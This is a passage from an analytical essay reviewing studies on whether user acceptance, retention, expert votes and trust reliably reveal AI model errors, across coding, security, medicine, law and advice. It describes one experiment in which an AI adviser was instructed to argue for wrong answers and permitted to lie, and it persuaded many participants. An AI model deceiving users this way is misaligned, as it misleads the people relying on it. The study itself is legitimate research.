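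*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026) compared how long human code and AI code written under human supervision last in real projects. It ran the comparison 44 ways, varying choices such as how to define a change to a line. The AI code lasted longer in 42 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. Most of the advantage came from Copilot. The advantage wasn't significant when the study counted each line once and defined changes by the code's syntax, so a company could find a significant advantage or not, depending on the measure it chose.

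The study also found no reliable difference between how quickly people change human code and code from Devin, an agent that does more of the work by itself. It could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more, so this isn't evidence that the two last equally long. The data also didn't show that AI code needed more bug fixes.

Retention is still a better signal than acceptance, because by then the programmer has had time to run the code and see whether it works. For the same reason, Cursor trains its Composer agent on whether edits stay in the code. But people change correct code when they need a new feature, and they leave wrong code alone when nobody has run it on an input that breaks it. Code can also last because nobody understands it well enough to change it. So retention should track correctness well for code that people run every day, but poorly for code that handles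 rare cases.

Colleagues provide another late signal when they review a change before it goes into the product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers seem to be catching problems that the programmer missed or left for them. An AI company that sees only the programmer's acceptance would record some code with such problems as a success.

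### Programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps

Programmers could also judge an AI tool by how much time it saves, since finding and fixing its errors takes time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can tell how much time it saves. The team, from the AI evaluation group METR, recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

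The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The sample is small, and one participant, writing on domenic.me, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40% for the slowdown. Even at the low end of that range, the developers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

The trial measured time and didn't compare code quality. The projects had strict review, so most of the merged code was probably good either way. The trial is relevant to ratings because people renew a subscription if they think the tool is worth having. The developers had seen every error they had to fix, and still judged the tool too favourably overall. If programmers are this bad at adding up the time they lose to errors, a renewal is weak evidence that a tool makes few errors.

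The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and the team couldn't accurately time people who ran several agents at once. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), a blog post, reports METR's new estimates as an 18% speed-up for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

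People may be right to like a tool that doesn't save time if it lets them do things they otherwise wouldn't attempt. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. But the survey relies on people's own estimates, a kind of evidence that the 2025 trial gave reason to doubt. It is unknown whether these estimates have become more accurate as the tools improved, and this is hard to test because some developers refuse to work without AI.

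### Letting people run the code before they vote

Public voting sites used to ask people to choose between two answers by reading them, which works badly for code. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a site that runs the code before people vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site shows the results side by side, for example as web pages or games. Users can click around, edit the code and run it again before choosing A, B, a tie or "both bad". The site waits until both programs have finished before showing either, so that people don't just vote for the faster model.

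Over five months, Zhuo and colleagues collected about 14,000 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. They also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, because collecting votes from the public was slow. They kept only conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run, which left 4,731 votes on ten models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest. The ranking was similar when Zhuo and colleagues compared only programs in the same language or in the same kind of environment.

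BigCodeArena's main analysis doesn't compare the votes with known correct answers. Voters could say which program was better on correctness, but that is also an opinion. No comparison group voted without running the code, so the votes can't show how much running it helps people judge. The ranking method treats "both bad" as a tie, so two broken programs count the same as two equally good ones. This is fine for ranking models, but it discards the voters' most direct reports of failure.

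Zhuo and colleagues tested how running the code affects AI judges. They asked models to predict the human vote, choosing between A, B and a tie, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.7% to 62.3%, though a few judges got worse. People's votes therefore depend on something in those results, which for a web page could easily be its appearance.

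Appearance matters for a web page or a game, but it does little to help a voter notice that a sorting program fails on an empty list. In Wen's experiment, evaluators who could write and run their own tests still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the model's training, which suggests that running code exposes only the errors that people think to test for. BigCodeArena could check this on its own data by writing hidden tests for requests with a definite right answer and measuring how often voters chose the program that passed more of them.

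### Security

Early evidence on security was mixed. Perry and colleagues (2022) had 47 students and professionals do five security-related tasks with or without an AI model called Codex. Those with the AI wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) found that, among 25 participants, those with Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder of two problems and did no worse on the easier one. Both experiments were small, and the models are long obsolete.

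*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial with 44 professional Java developers. Each did one task with Copilot, which used GPT-4o at the time, and the other without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder task was to let a program read the number of unread messages in a Gmail account with the owner's permission. Mousavi and colleagues told the developers they would assess both correctness and security. Each figure in the table is for 22 developers.

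| Result | Without AI | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: working code | 22 | 22 |
| Connection task: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Gmail task: working code | 10 | 20 |
| Gmail task: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure code, either task | 0 | 0 |
| Connection task: said their code was insecure | 3 | 1 |
| Gmail task: said their code was insecure | 5 | 2 |

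Copilot doubled the number of developers who got the Gmail task working, so they had good reason to approve of it. It made no significant difference to security. Everyone who did the connection task, with or without AI, left out the check that confirms the server's identity. The code worked without that check, but an attacker could impersonate the server.

If we treat the developers' opinions of their own code as ratings, Copilot users noticed a security problem in 3 of 44 attempts and the other developers in 8 of 44. That difference could be chance, but both detection rates are very low. Mousavi and colleagues couldn't have measured the false-alarm rate, because nobody wrote secure code that could be wrongly flagged. Training has a similar difficulty, because if every suggestion has the same flaw, people's choices between suggestions can't teach a model to fix it.

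Copilot often wrote more secure code when asked to. Mousavi and colleagues took the developers' saved chats and added a request to improve the code based on security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 cases in which the connection used an outdated or unspecified version of the encryption standard, and added the missing server check in 42% of cases. It didn't fix the main weaknesses in the Gmail task. Only two of the 44 developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot.

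Knowing about a security risk doesn't seem to be enough to make people mention it to an AI assistant. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them do security-related tasks with an assistant. None of them put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. Bappy and colleagues conclude that people now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. If that is typical, programmers often accept code before thinking about security, and in those cases the acceptance that the company records doesn't reflect a judgment about whether the code is secure.

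In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed programmers about tools that suggest their next edit, sometimes in another file. Of the 269 people whose answers they analysed, 81.1% had noticed insecure suggestions, and 62.4% had seen the tool suggest test data, such as a password written into the code, for a live product. Yet only 12.3% said they explicitly checked security, while 57.2% focused on whether the logic worked, and 55.0% said they accepted suggestions because the code looked clean.

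These are self-reported habits, and nearly a third of the respondents worked in security, so programmers in general may check even less. The 81.1% counts anyone who has ever noticed a security problem, and respondents couldn't report the ones they missed, so it doesn't show that people catch most of them.

Lyu and colleagues also tested four commercial editors in situations designed to provoke insecure suggestions. In one, a programmer typed insecure code and then undid it. The editors keep a history of recent edits, including undone ones, and 90% of the 40 suggestions that followed were insecure. The tests don't show how often this happens in normal work, but they do show that an editor can fail to treat an undo as a clear sign that the programmer didn't want the code.

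The company behind a code editor could measure how well acceptance and retention track correctness and security. It would save accepted and rejected suggestions, run both through tests that neither the programmers nor the model had seen, and have security specialists examine a sample without knowing which suggestions had been accepted. It would also record whether the accepted code was still there three months later. If accepted code passed the tests much more often than rejected code of similar length shown to the same programmers, acceptance would track whether code works. If the gap were wider for accepted code that lasted, that would justify training on retention. If accepted and rejected code had equally many security holes, and programmers kept insecure code as long as secure code, companies would need another signal to train their models to write secure code.

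## Do expert raters catch errors that others miss?

Programmers can run the code an AI wrote, but doctors, lawyers and scientists usually have to judge an answer from what they already know. Expertise improves ratings only if experts notice more errors and then vote for the more accurate answer. The optimists' second premise is that judging from knowledge works well enough, because the heaviest users know their field and recognise mistakes. But someone can notice a mistake and still prefer the answer that contains it, because the rest of it is more thorough or easier to read.

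### Laypeople and experts on the same answers

The best recent comparison is about emotional support. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two annotators from a university counselling programme labelled what each of 60 replies did. Ninety-four American adults did the same for 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people judging each reply.

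Chi and colleagues focused mainly on endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's view of why something happened or who was to blame. This can feel supportive while reinforcing a one-sided account. They counted a behaviour as present if both trained annotators marked it, and as noticed if most of the laypeople marked it.

| Behaviour | Laypeople reported it when it was present | Laypeople reported it when it was absent | Agreement between the two trained annotators (1 is perfect) |
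|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user | 86% | 41% | 0.80 |
| Suggesting another way to see the situation | 67% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% | 14% | 0.40 |

Laypeople missed four in ten endorsements, though with only 30 to find, the true detection rate could be between 42% and 75%. But the gap between the first two columns is about 46 points for all three behaviours, so laypeople were no worse at recognising endorsement than at recognising comfort, only more reluctant to report it.

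These figures come from majority votes, but a company usually gets only one person's rating of an answer. If the three people judging a reply were equally good and judged independently, each would notice about 57% of endorsements and wrongly report an endorsement in 24% of replies without one. In the approval formula, d − f would fall from 0.46 to about 0.33.

The study can't show how often experts catch errors, because it used the trained annotators' judgments as the right answers. The two annotators often disagreed about endorsement, so the cases they both marked were probably the obvious ones, and laypeople may miss more of the others. Endorsement also isn't always a mistake, since the user may be right.

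Two AI judges, whose scores agreed fairly well with the annotators', found that the friend replies endorsed the user's account of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies. But laypeople rated the two about equally helpful overall, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) also found that in 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. Several crowdworkers rated each reply, so a typical crowdworker would have made this mistake less often.

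### How many errors experts catch

Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones, so d − f was 0.34. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. They rarely changed their own ratings of the videos afterwards.

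Scientists miss errors even in answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with three scientists to list 20 kinds of error in AI answers to questions about research. They then watched ten other scientists judge answers about their own papers. The scientists noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without help. The checklist seemed to help them find subtler problems they had overlooked, particularly invented details and faulty citations. The study is useful for describing the kinds of error experts overlook, but it had only ten raters and did not count the errors they missed, so it can't show how often experts miss them.

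The paper also describes an AI answer about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. An AI developer marked the answer as lacking detail. A scientist who knew the project saw that it had left out the main early test, where the team had learned most of what it needed to improve the array. A thumbs-down from either would have looked the same, but only the scientist could say what to fix.

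The most detailed evidence on doctors comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They said whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

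In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these. When they thought none of the sources supported the AI, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases, but when they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The sources were not randomly assigned, so the questions where they appeared to support the AI may have been harder. Still, these citations seem to have persuaded doctors to give up correct answers.

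The doctors' judgments of the sources also give a rough estimate of d and f. Three doctors judged the sources for each of 192 questions. If we count an answer as disapproved when most of them found no supporting source, the paper's percentages imply that they disapproved of 13 of the 24 wrong answers and 25 of the 168 correct ones. That makes d about 54%, f about 15% and d − f about 0.39. The estimate is rough because Chanda and colleagues told the doctors to judge the sources and ignore whether they believed the answer.

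Experts are also weaker judges when the AI is more accurate than they are. The system in this experiment was right about 88% of the time, well above the doctors' unaided score. When only the doctor or only the AI was right, it was the AI in 171 of 219 cases. A doctor who rejected every answer that differed from their own would mostly have rejected correct ones. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found a smaller gap in the same direction. Physicians got 85.6% of 90 questions right, while a group of AI models, counted as right when at least half of them were, got 94.4%. That difference could be due to chance.

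### The evidence from law

In law, some errors get past everyone who should have checked for them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number has risen every year. Lawyers filed some of them, and people representing themselves filed others. Looking up a cited case is about the easiest check a lawyer can do, so the lawyers' errors probably come more from not checking than from a lack of knowledge. Court records don't include errors that lawyers caught before filing, so we can't use them to calculate how often lawyers catch such errors.

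Harder errors take more knowledge to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that the AI tools in two large legal databases often cite real cases that don't support the stated point. A layperson who looks up such a case will find that it exists but may not be able to tell that it doesn't support the point.

Laypeople seem to judge legal advice largely by how it sounds. In a 2024 experiment, *Objection Overruled!*, they were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from lawyers when they didn't know the source. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues studied Reddit users who had sought legal advice from AI. A minority checked the advice by asking several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Others acted because the advice looked like a lawyer's and reassured them.

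Lawyers very likely catch more errors of substance than laypeople do, but these studies don't show how many more because none of them gave both groups the same flawed advice.

### What clinicians say they are voting for

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a voting site like Chatbot Arena, but for clinicians asking their own medical questions. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Newer models have since replaced all 12.

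Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 votes. About a third of the reasons were about depth and detail, and about a fifth were about accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, clinicians also mentioned clarity more often than accuracy, but accuracy ranks second in the paper's breakdown of the reasons.

This doesn't show that the clinicians cared more about depth than accuracy, because accuracy couldn't be the reason for choosing between two correct answers. Some clinicians did catch errors. One rejected both answers to a question about a microscope image, partly because one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver. But Wu and colleagues didn't check which answers were correct, and they warn that clinicians may have preferred answers that were persuasive but wrong.

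The time clinicians took suggests that they missed some errors. They spent a median of 55 seconds on a pair of answers. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others, so a typical pair has about 1,300 words and takes roughly five minutes to read, which means most clinicians must have skimmed. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, though adjusting for style barely changed the overall ranking of the models.

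Other surveys show a difference between what raters say matters and the reasons they give for a choice. Most participants in *Preferences of Chinese Dermatologists for Large Language Model Responses* called accuracy their top priority when judging an answer. In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, which covered heart failure, raters who chose the most popular model cited clearer explanations 35.1% of the time, more complete content 31.3% and better fit with clinical practice 13.7%. Both results make sense if raters first rule out answers that seem inaccurate and then choose among the rest for other reasons.

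### Does the vote follow the clinician's own view of accuracy?

In a larger project, described in the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference paper *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 votes by 736 clinicians on 13 models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for accuracy and for harmlessness, and a score of −1 or lower counted as a failure. Models that clinicians often preferred still failed at substantial rates.

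*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), the team's longer paper, covers 26,804 votes. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, failed on accuracy in 18.4% of ratings and on harmlessness in 18.0%. The second most preferred model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 5.1% and 7.2%, respectively.

Clinicians voted only on which of two answers was better, so a high failure rate doesn't mean that they voted badly. On questions about heart tracings (ECGs), 87% of answers failed on accuracy, so clinicians must often have chosen between two wrong answers. The models also answered different sets of questions, and the ones that could read images got the ECGs, which raised their failure rates.

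The ranking of models is therefore hard to interpret. Across the 12 models in the paper's table, the rank correlation between being preferred and having fewer accuracy failures is only about 0.08. It rises to about 0.66 without two Llama models, whose wide error margins suggest that few clinicians scored them for accuracy.

The individual votes are more informative. For about 5,160 of them, the clinician who voted had also scored both answers.

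| The clinician's score for the answer they chose | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer's | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

When clinicians thought one answer was more accurate, they voted for it about 97% of the time. In 39% of votes the chosen answer scored no higher on accuracy than the other, but nearly all of those were ties, so the clinicians had to choose on some other basis. Elhassan and colleagues nevertheless call preference a poor proxy for safety, partly because of that 39%.

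Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different scores predict the votes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59. They conclude that surface features slightly outweigh safety. All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two sets mostly carry the same information. Completeness isn't really a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a drug interaction can be a serious error.

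Clinicians' votes follow their own opinion of accuracy, but the study can't show whether that opinion is right, because nobody checked the answers independently. A clinician who missed an error would score the wrong answer as accurate and vote for it, and this would count as agreement in the table. Clinicians may also have given higher accuracy scores to answers they already liked. They agreed with each other less about accuracy than about harmlessness, so some of them were probably wrong.

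Long answers seem to make the problem worse. Among shorter answers, the models that clinicians preferred tended to score higher on accuracy (correlation 0.62). Among longer answers, preference and accuracy were unrelated (0.01), and answers failed on accuracy about twice as often (49.6% versus 24.1%). We would expect this pattern if busy clinicians skim long answers, but harder cases may also call for longer answers.

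Experts don't necessarily agree more when they spend more time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five experts, four of them with PhDs, to rank AI-written research reports. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports, and agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The researchers conclude that overall preferences are useful for ranking whole systems, but they advise asking experts directly about particular qualities, such as whether the citations support the claims.

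### Doctors and OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, an AI system trained on medical literature, suggests treatments and cites references. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 40% of doctors use it. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general models beat both OpenEvidence and a similar product from UpToDate. If the comparison is right, many doctors may be choosing a less accurate product.

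The general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on medical licensing questions and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On a test of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the answers to such tests, which could bias the results in their favour. Oermann's team then added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Twelve doctors judged the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them, and the general models again did better.

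OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules require. UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample and no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer, and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the study. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, found the doctors' questions the most convincing part, but said that judging answers as a whole favours general models because they are more fluent.

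A later preprint found that OpenEvidence was better. The company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers. Both results on real questions depend on doctors' ratings, and doctors may miss errors. The licensing questions have known answers, but the general models may have had an unfair advantage on them.

The case doesn't show that doctors fail to notice OpenEvidence's errors. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that he gets better answers from it, partly because of its layout and references. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, uses it to look up things like drug doses and takes difficult cases to a general model. This division of work is sensible even if the general model is more accurate overall.

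A doctor might also never notice the difference. If the 7.8-point gap on licensing questions held in daily practice, and doctors judged answers about as well as the dermatology doctors judged sources (d − f = 0.39), approval would differ by about 3 points. A better layout could easily offset that.

### How many raters are experts?

Expert ratings help a developer only if they make up enough of the total. Suppose that a share x of ratings comes from the good raters in the approval example, for whom d − f is 0.85, and the rest from the weak ones, for whom it is 0.1. For all the ratings together, d − f is then

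0.1 + 0.75x.

If one rating in ten comes from a good rater, d − f is only 0.175. A 95% accurate model would beat a 90% accurate rival with 2 points more appeal only if good raters supplied more than 40% of the ratings. A developer could instead give good raters' ratings more weight, if it knew who they were.

MedArena checks its users' credentials. Wu and colleagues describe the users of Chatbot Arena (now called LM Arena) as mostly laypeople but give no figures. Figures on users' professions wouldn't be enough to show who can catch errors, because professionals often ask an AI about things they don't know. Even on questions in their own field, the dermatology doctors got 29% wrong without help.

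Researchers could test both whether raters notice errors and whether errors change their preferences. They would show pairs of answers, one containing an error confirmed by independent specialists, to experts in the exact subject, professionals from neighbouring fields and laypeople. Participants would vote, learn about the error, and vote again. If experts chose the correct answer much more often than laypeople in the first vote, expertise would make ratings more reliable. If experts chose the wrong answer and then switched, they had missed the error, and developers would need better checks. If they still preferred the wrong answer after learning about the error, developers would need to ask about accuracy separately from overall preference.

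## Do users stop trusting an AI after they see it fail?

Experts can't lose trust over errors they miss. The optimists' third premise, like the repeat-purchase argument, is about errors that people notice. The premise is that each of these errors lowers their trust in the seller. Psychologists were studying how people react to a machine's mistakes well before chatbots, and found that people sometimes react so strongly that they switch to a worse adviser.

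### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants played the role of university admissions officers, using facts about past business students, such as test scores and work experience, to guess each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. Before the paid part, one group saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, one saw how accurate their own forecasts were, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

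Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. In five experiments with 2,367 participants in total, a model was more accurate than the participants every time. In all four of the experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's results and the human results, 83% had seen the model do better. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

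Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The model missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentiles on average, and guessing 50 every time would have missed by about 25. But people were wrong to go back to their own forecasts, which missed by about 27. Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, but seeing their own results barely changed their confidence in themselves.

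People also seem to have reacted less when the model was much more accurate than they were. In two experiments where people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that seeing both sets of results decided everyone's choice, the effect was about 0.38 in the first student experiment and 0.12 to 0.15 in the airline ones (calculated from the published test statistics). The airline experiments also used different people and smaller payments, so accuracy may not be the only reason.

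Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite, that people tend to prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two findings are compatible, because most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the model if they hadn't seen it perform. People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes. The subject also matters. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes.

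In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave 288 people a model that forecast pupils' maths results and told them that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and they moved the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average. In another experiment in the paper, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were, and more likely to use it again.

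The model was the same in both groups, so in the approval formula the option to adjust was pure appeal, worth 44 points in this experiment. A 5-point difference in accuracy would be hard to detect next to an effect that large. Chatbot users can always edit or ignore an answer, so we should expect them to be more forgiving than people who could only accept or reject a model's forecasts. An AI company may gain more tolerance of its errors by adding an edit button than by removing some of the errors.

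Seeing results can also make people less averse to algorithms. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, cites a forecasting study by Filiz and colleagues in which aversion fell as people learned from experience how well the algorithm did compared with them. Dietvorst's participants could make the same comparison and still avoided the model, so feedback doesn't always have this effect. The review also cites an experiment in which people relied too little on both human and AI agents that were better than they were. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may just be reluctance to hand over a decision.

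### Trust with and without feedback

Those algorithms produced numbers, whereas a chatbot can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people learn over several conversations how reliable a chatbot is.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard enough that students got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answer afterwards. Jones and colleagues told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.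 Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had been right 4 times out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
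| The one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| The one they were most confidently right about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people saw the correct answers, they followed the adviser with the better record more often. When they didn't, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 48% for the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% for the one that had always been right could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The last two rows are better evidence on feedback than a comparison of the first two, because they come from an experiment that randomly decided who saw the correct answers, while the first two come from separate experiments.

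In that experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, and the participants had been confidently right before the conversation. Two thirds of the people with a reliable adviser gave up a correct answer because of it, compared with one fifth of those who knew theirs was unreliable. The people with a reliable adviser had sensibly learned to trust it, but they also trusted it the one time it was wrong. This is overreliance, and a more accurate model can cause more of it on its remaining errors.

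Participants also gave up trust slowly. In the first experiment, 61% of people who watched the adviser get four out of four questions wrong still followed it on a question they were unsure about. The adviser's arguments mattered a lot. In the third experiment, some participants got a short hint naming the adviser's answer instead of a discussion. Among those who saw the correct answers, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong.

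A fourth experiment, with adults from the general US population, compared AI advisers with human ones. All participants saw the correct answers. They followed an AI adviser 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Mistakes therefore reduced trust in the AI much more, as Dietvorst's work would predict, but people had trusted it so much at the start that they still followed it at least as often as the humans. The human advisers often argued badly even for correct answers, which may be why a good record helped them so little.

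These experiments have several limits. Nobody earned money for being right, the first three used students at one university, and all five conversations took place in one session. The adviser was also trying to persuade people of whatever answer it had been given, while an ordinary chatbot's errors are usually accidental. The models were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are no longer the strongest available.

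### What people's ratings recorded

At the end, Jones and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to follow the adviser's advice in a real situation and how often it had said something wrong. These ratings are closer to what an AI company collects.

| Rating | Right 4 times out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow its advice, correct answers shown | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
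| Would follow its advice, correct answers not shown | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong, correct answers shown | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong, correct answers not shown | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Even among people who saw the correct answers, an adviser that had been right every time scored only 0.2 points higher on the first question than one that had been right half the time, so a general rating would barely separate the two. On the second question, they were 1.6 points apart. In the fourth experiment, the gap on the first question was larger (5.4 against 4.3), so the 0.2 may be unusually small. Still, a developer who wants to know about errors should probably ask about them directly.

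People who weren't shown the correct answers still reported fewer mistakes from the adviser that had always been right. They must have noticed something in the conversations, although it didn't affect whether they followed the adviser in the fifth one. Ratings were more informative than behaviour here. Even the adviser that people rated 2.5 for reliability had persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation, shortly before they rated it. This weakens the case for relying on renewals and continued use, because people can keep following an AI they would rate badly.

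People can also reject a wrong answer without trusting its source any less. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when people who never saw the correct answers disagreed with the adviser, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They were fairly sure of themselves on these questions. But later they followed the adviser that had been wrong as readily as the one that had been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer without being confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

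If we count a switch to the adviser's answer as approval, then d − f in the approval formula is the share of right answers that people accept minus the share of wrong ones. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that this gap is about 0.01 for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 0.17 for people who were 90% confident. These estimates cover only cases where the adviser disagreed with the participant and tried hard to win, so the gap may be larger in ordinary chat. Still, people mostly ask chatbots about things they aren't sure of, where the estimate is close to zero.

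### Trust after a hallucination

Outside the laboratory, people's reactions to errors vary a lot. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% thought they had encountered one. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a significant fall.

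Someone whose trust didn't change may never have trusted the chatbot much. One person had been "very skeptical from the beginning". About 11% said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake, and one of them relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but never for important questions on unfamiliar subjects. That is a sensible way to use an unreliable source, but a company that counts only how often people come back would consider this person a loyal customer.

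The 31% is also hard to interpret because the survey showed people an example of a hallucination, and some lost trust when they saw it. One wrote that the example made them feel insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me". This person had learned that chatbots in general make mistakes, not that a particular company's model does, so they had no new reason to prefer one company over another. If many people react like this, errors may reduce the use of AI without benefiting the companies that make fewer of them.

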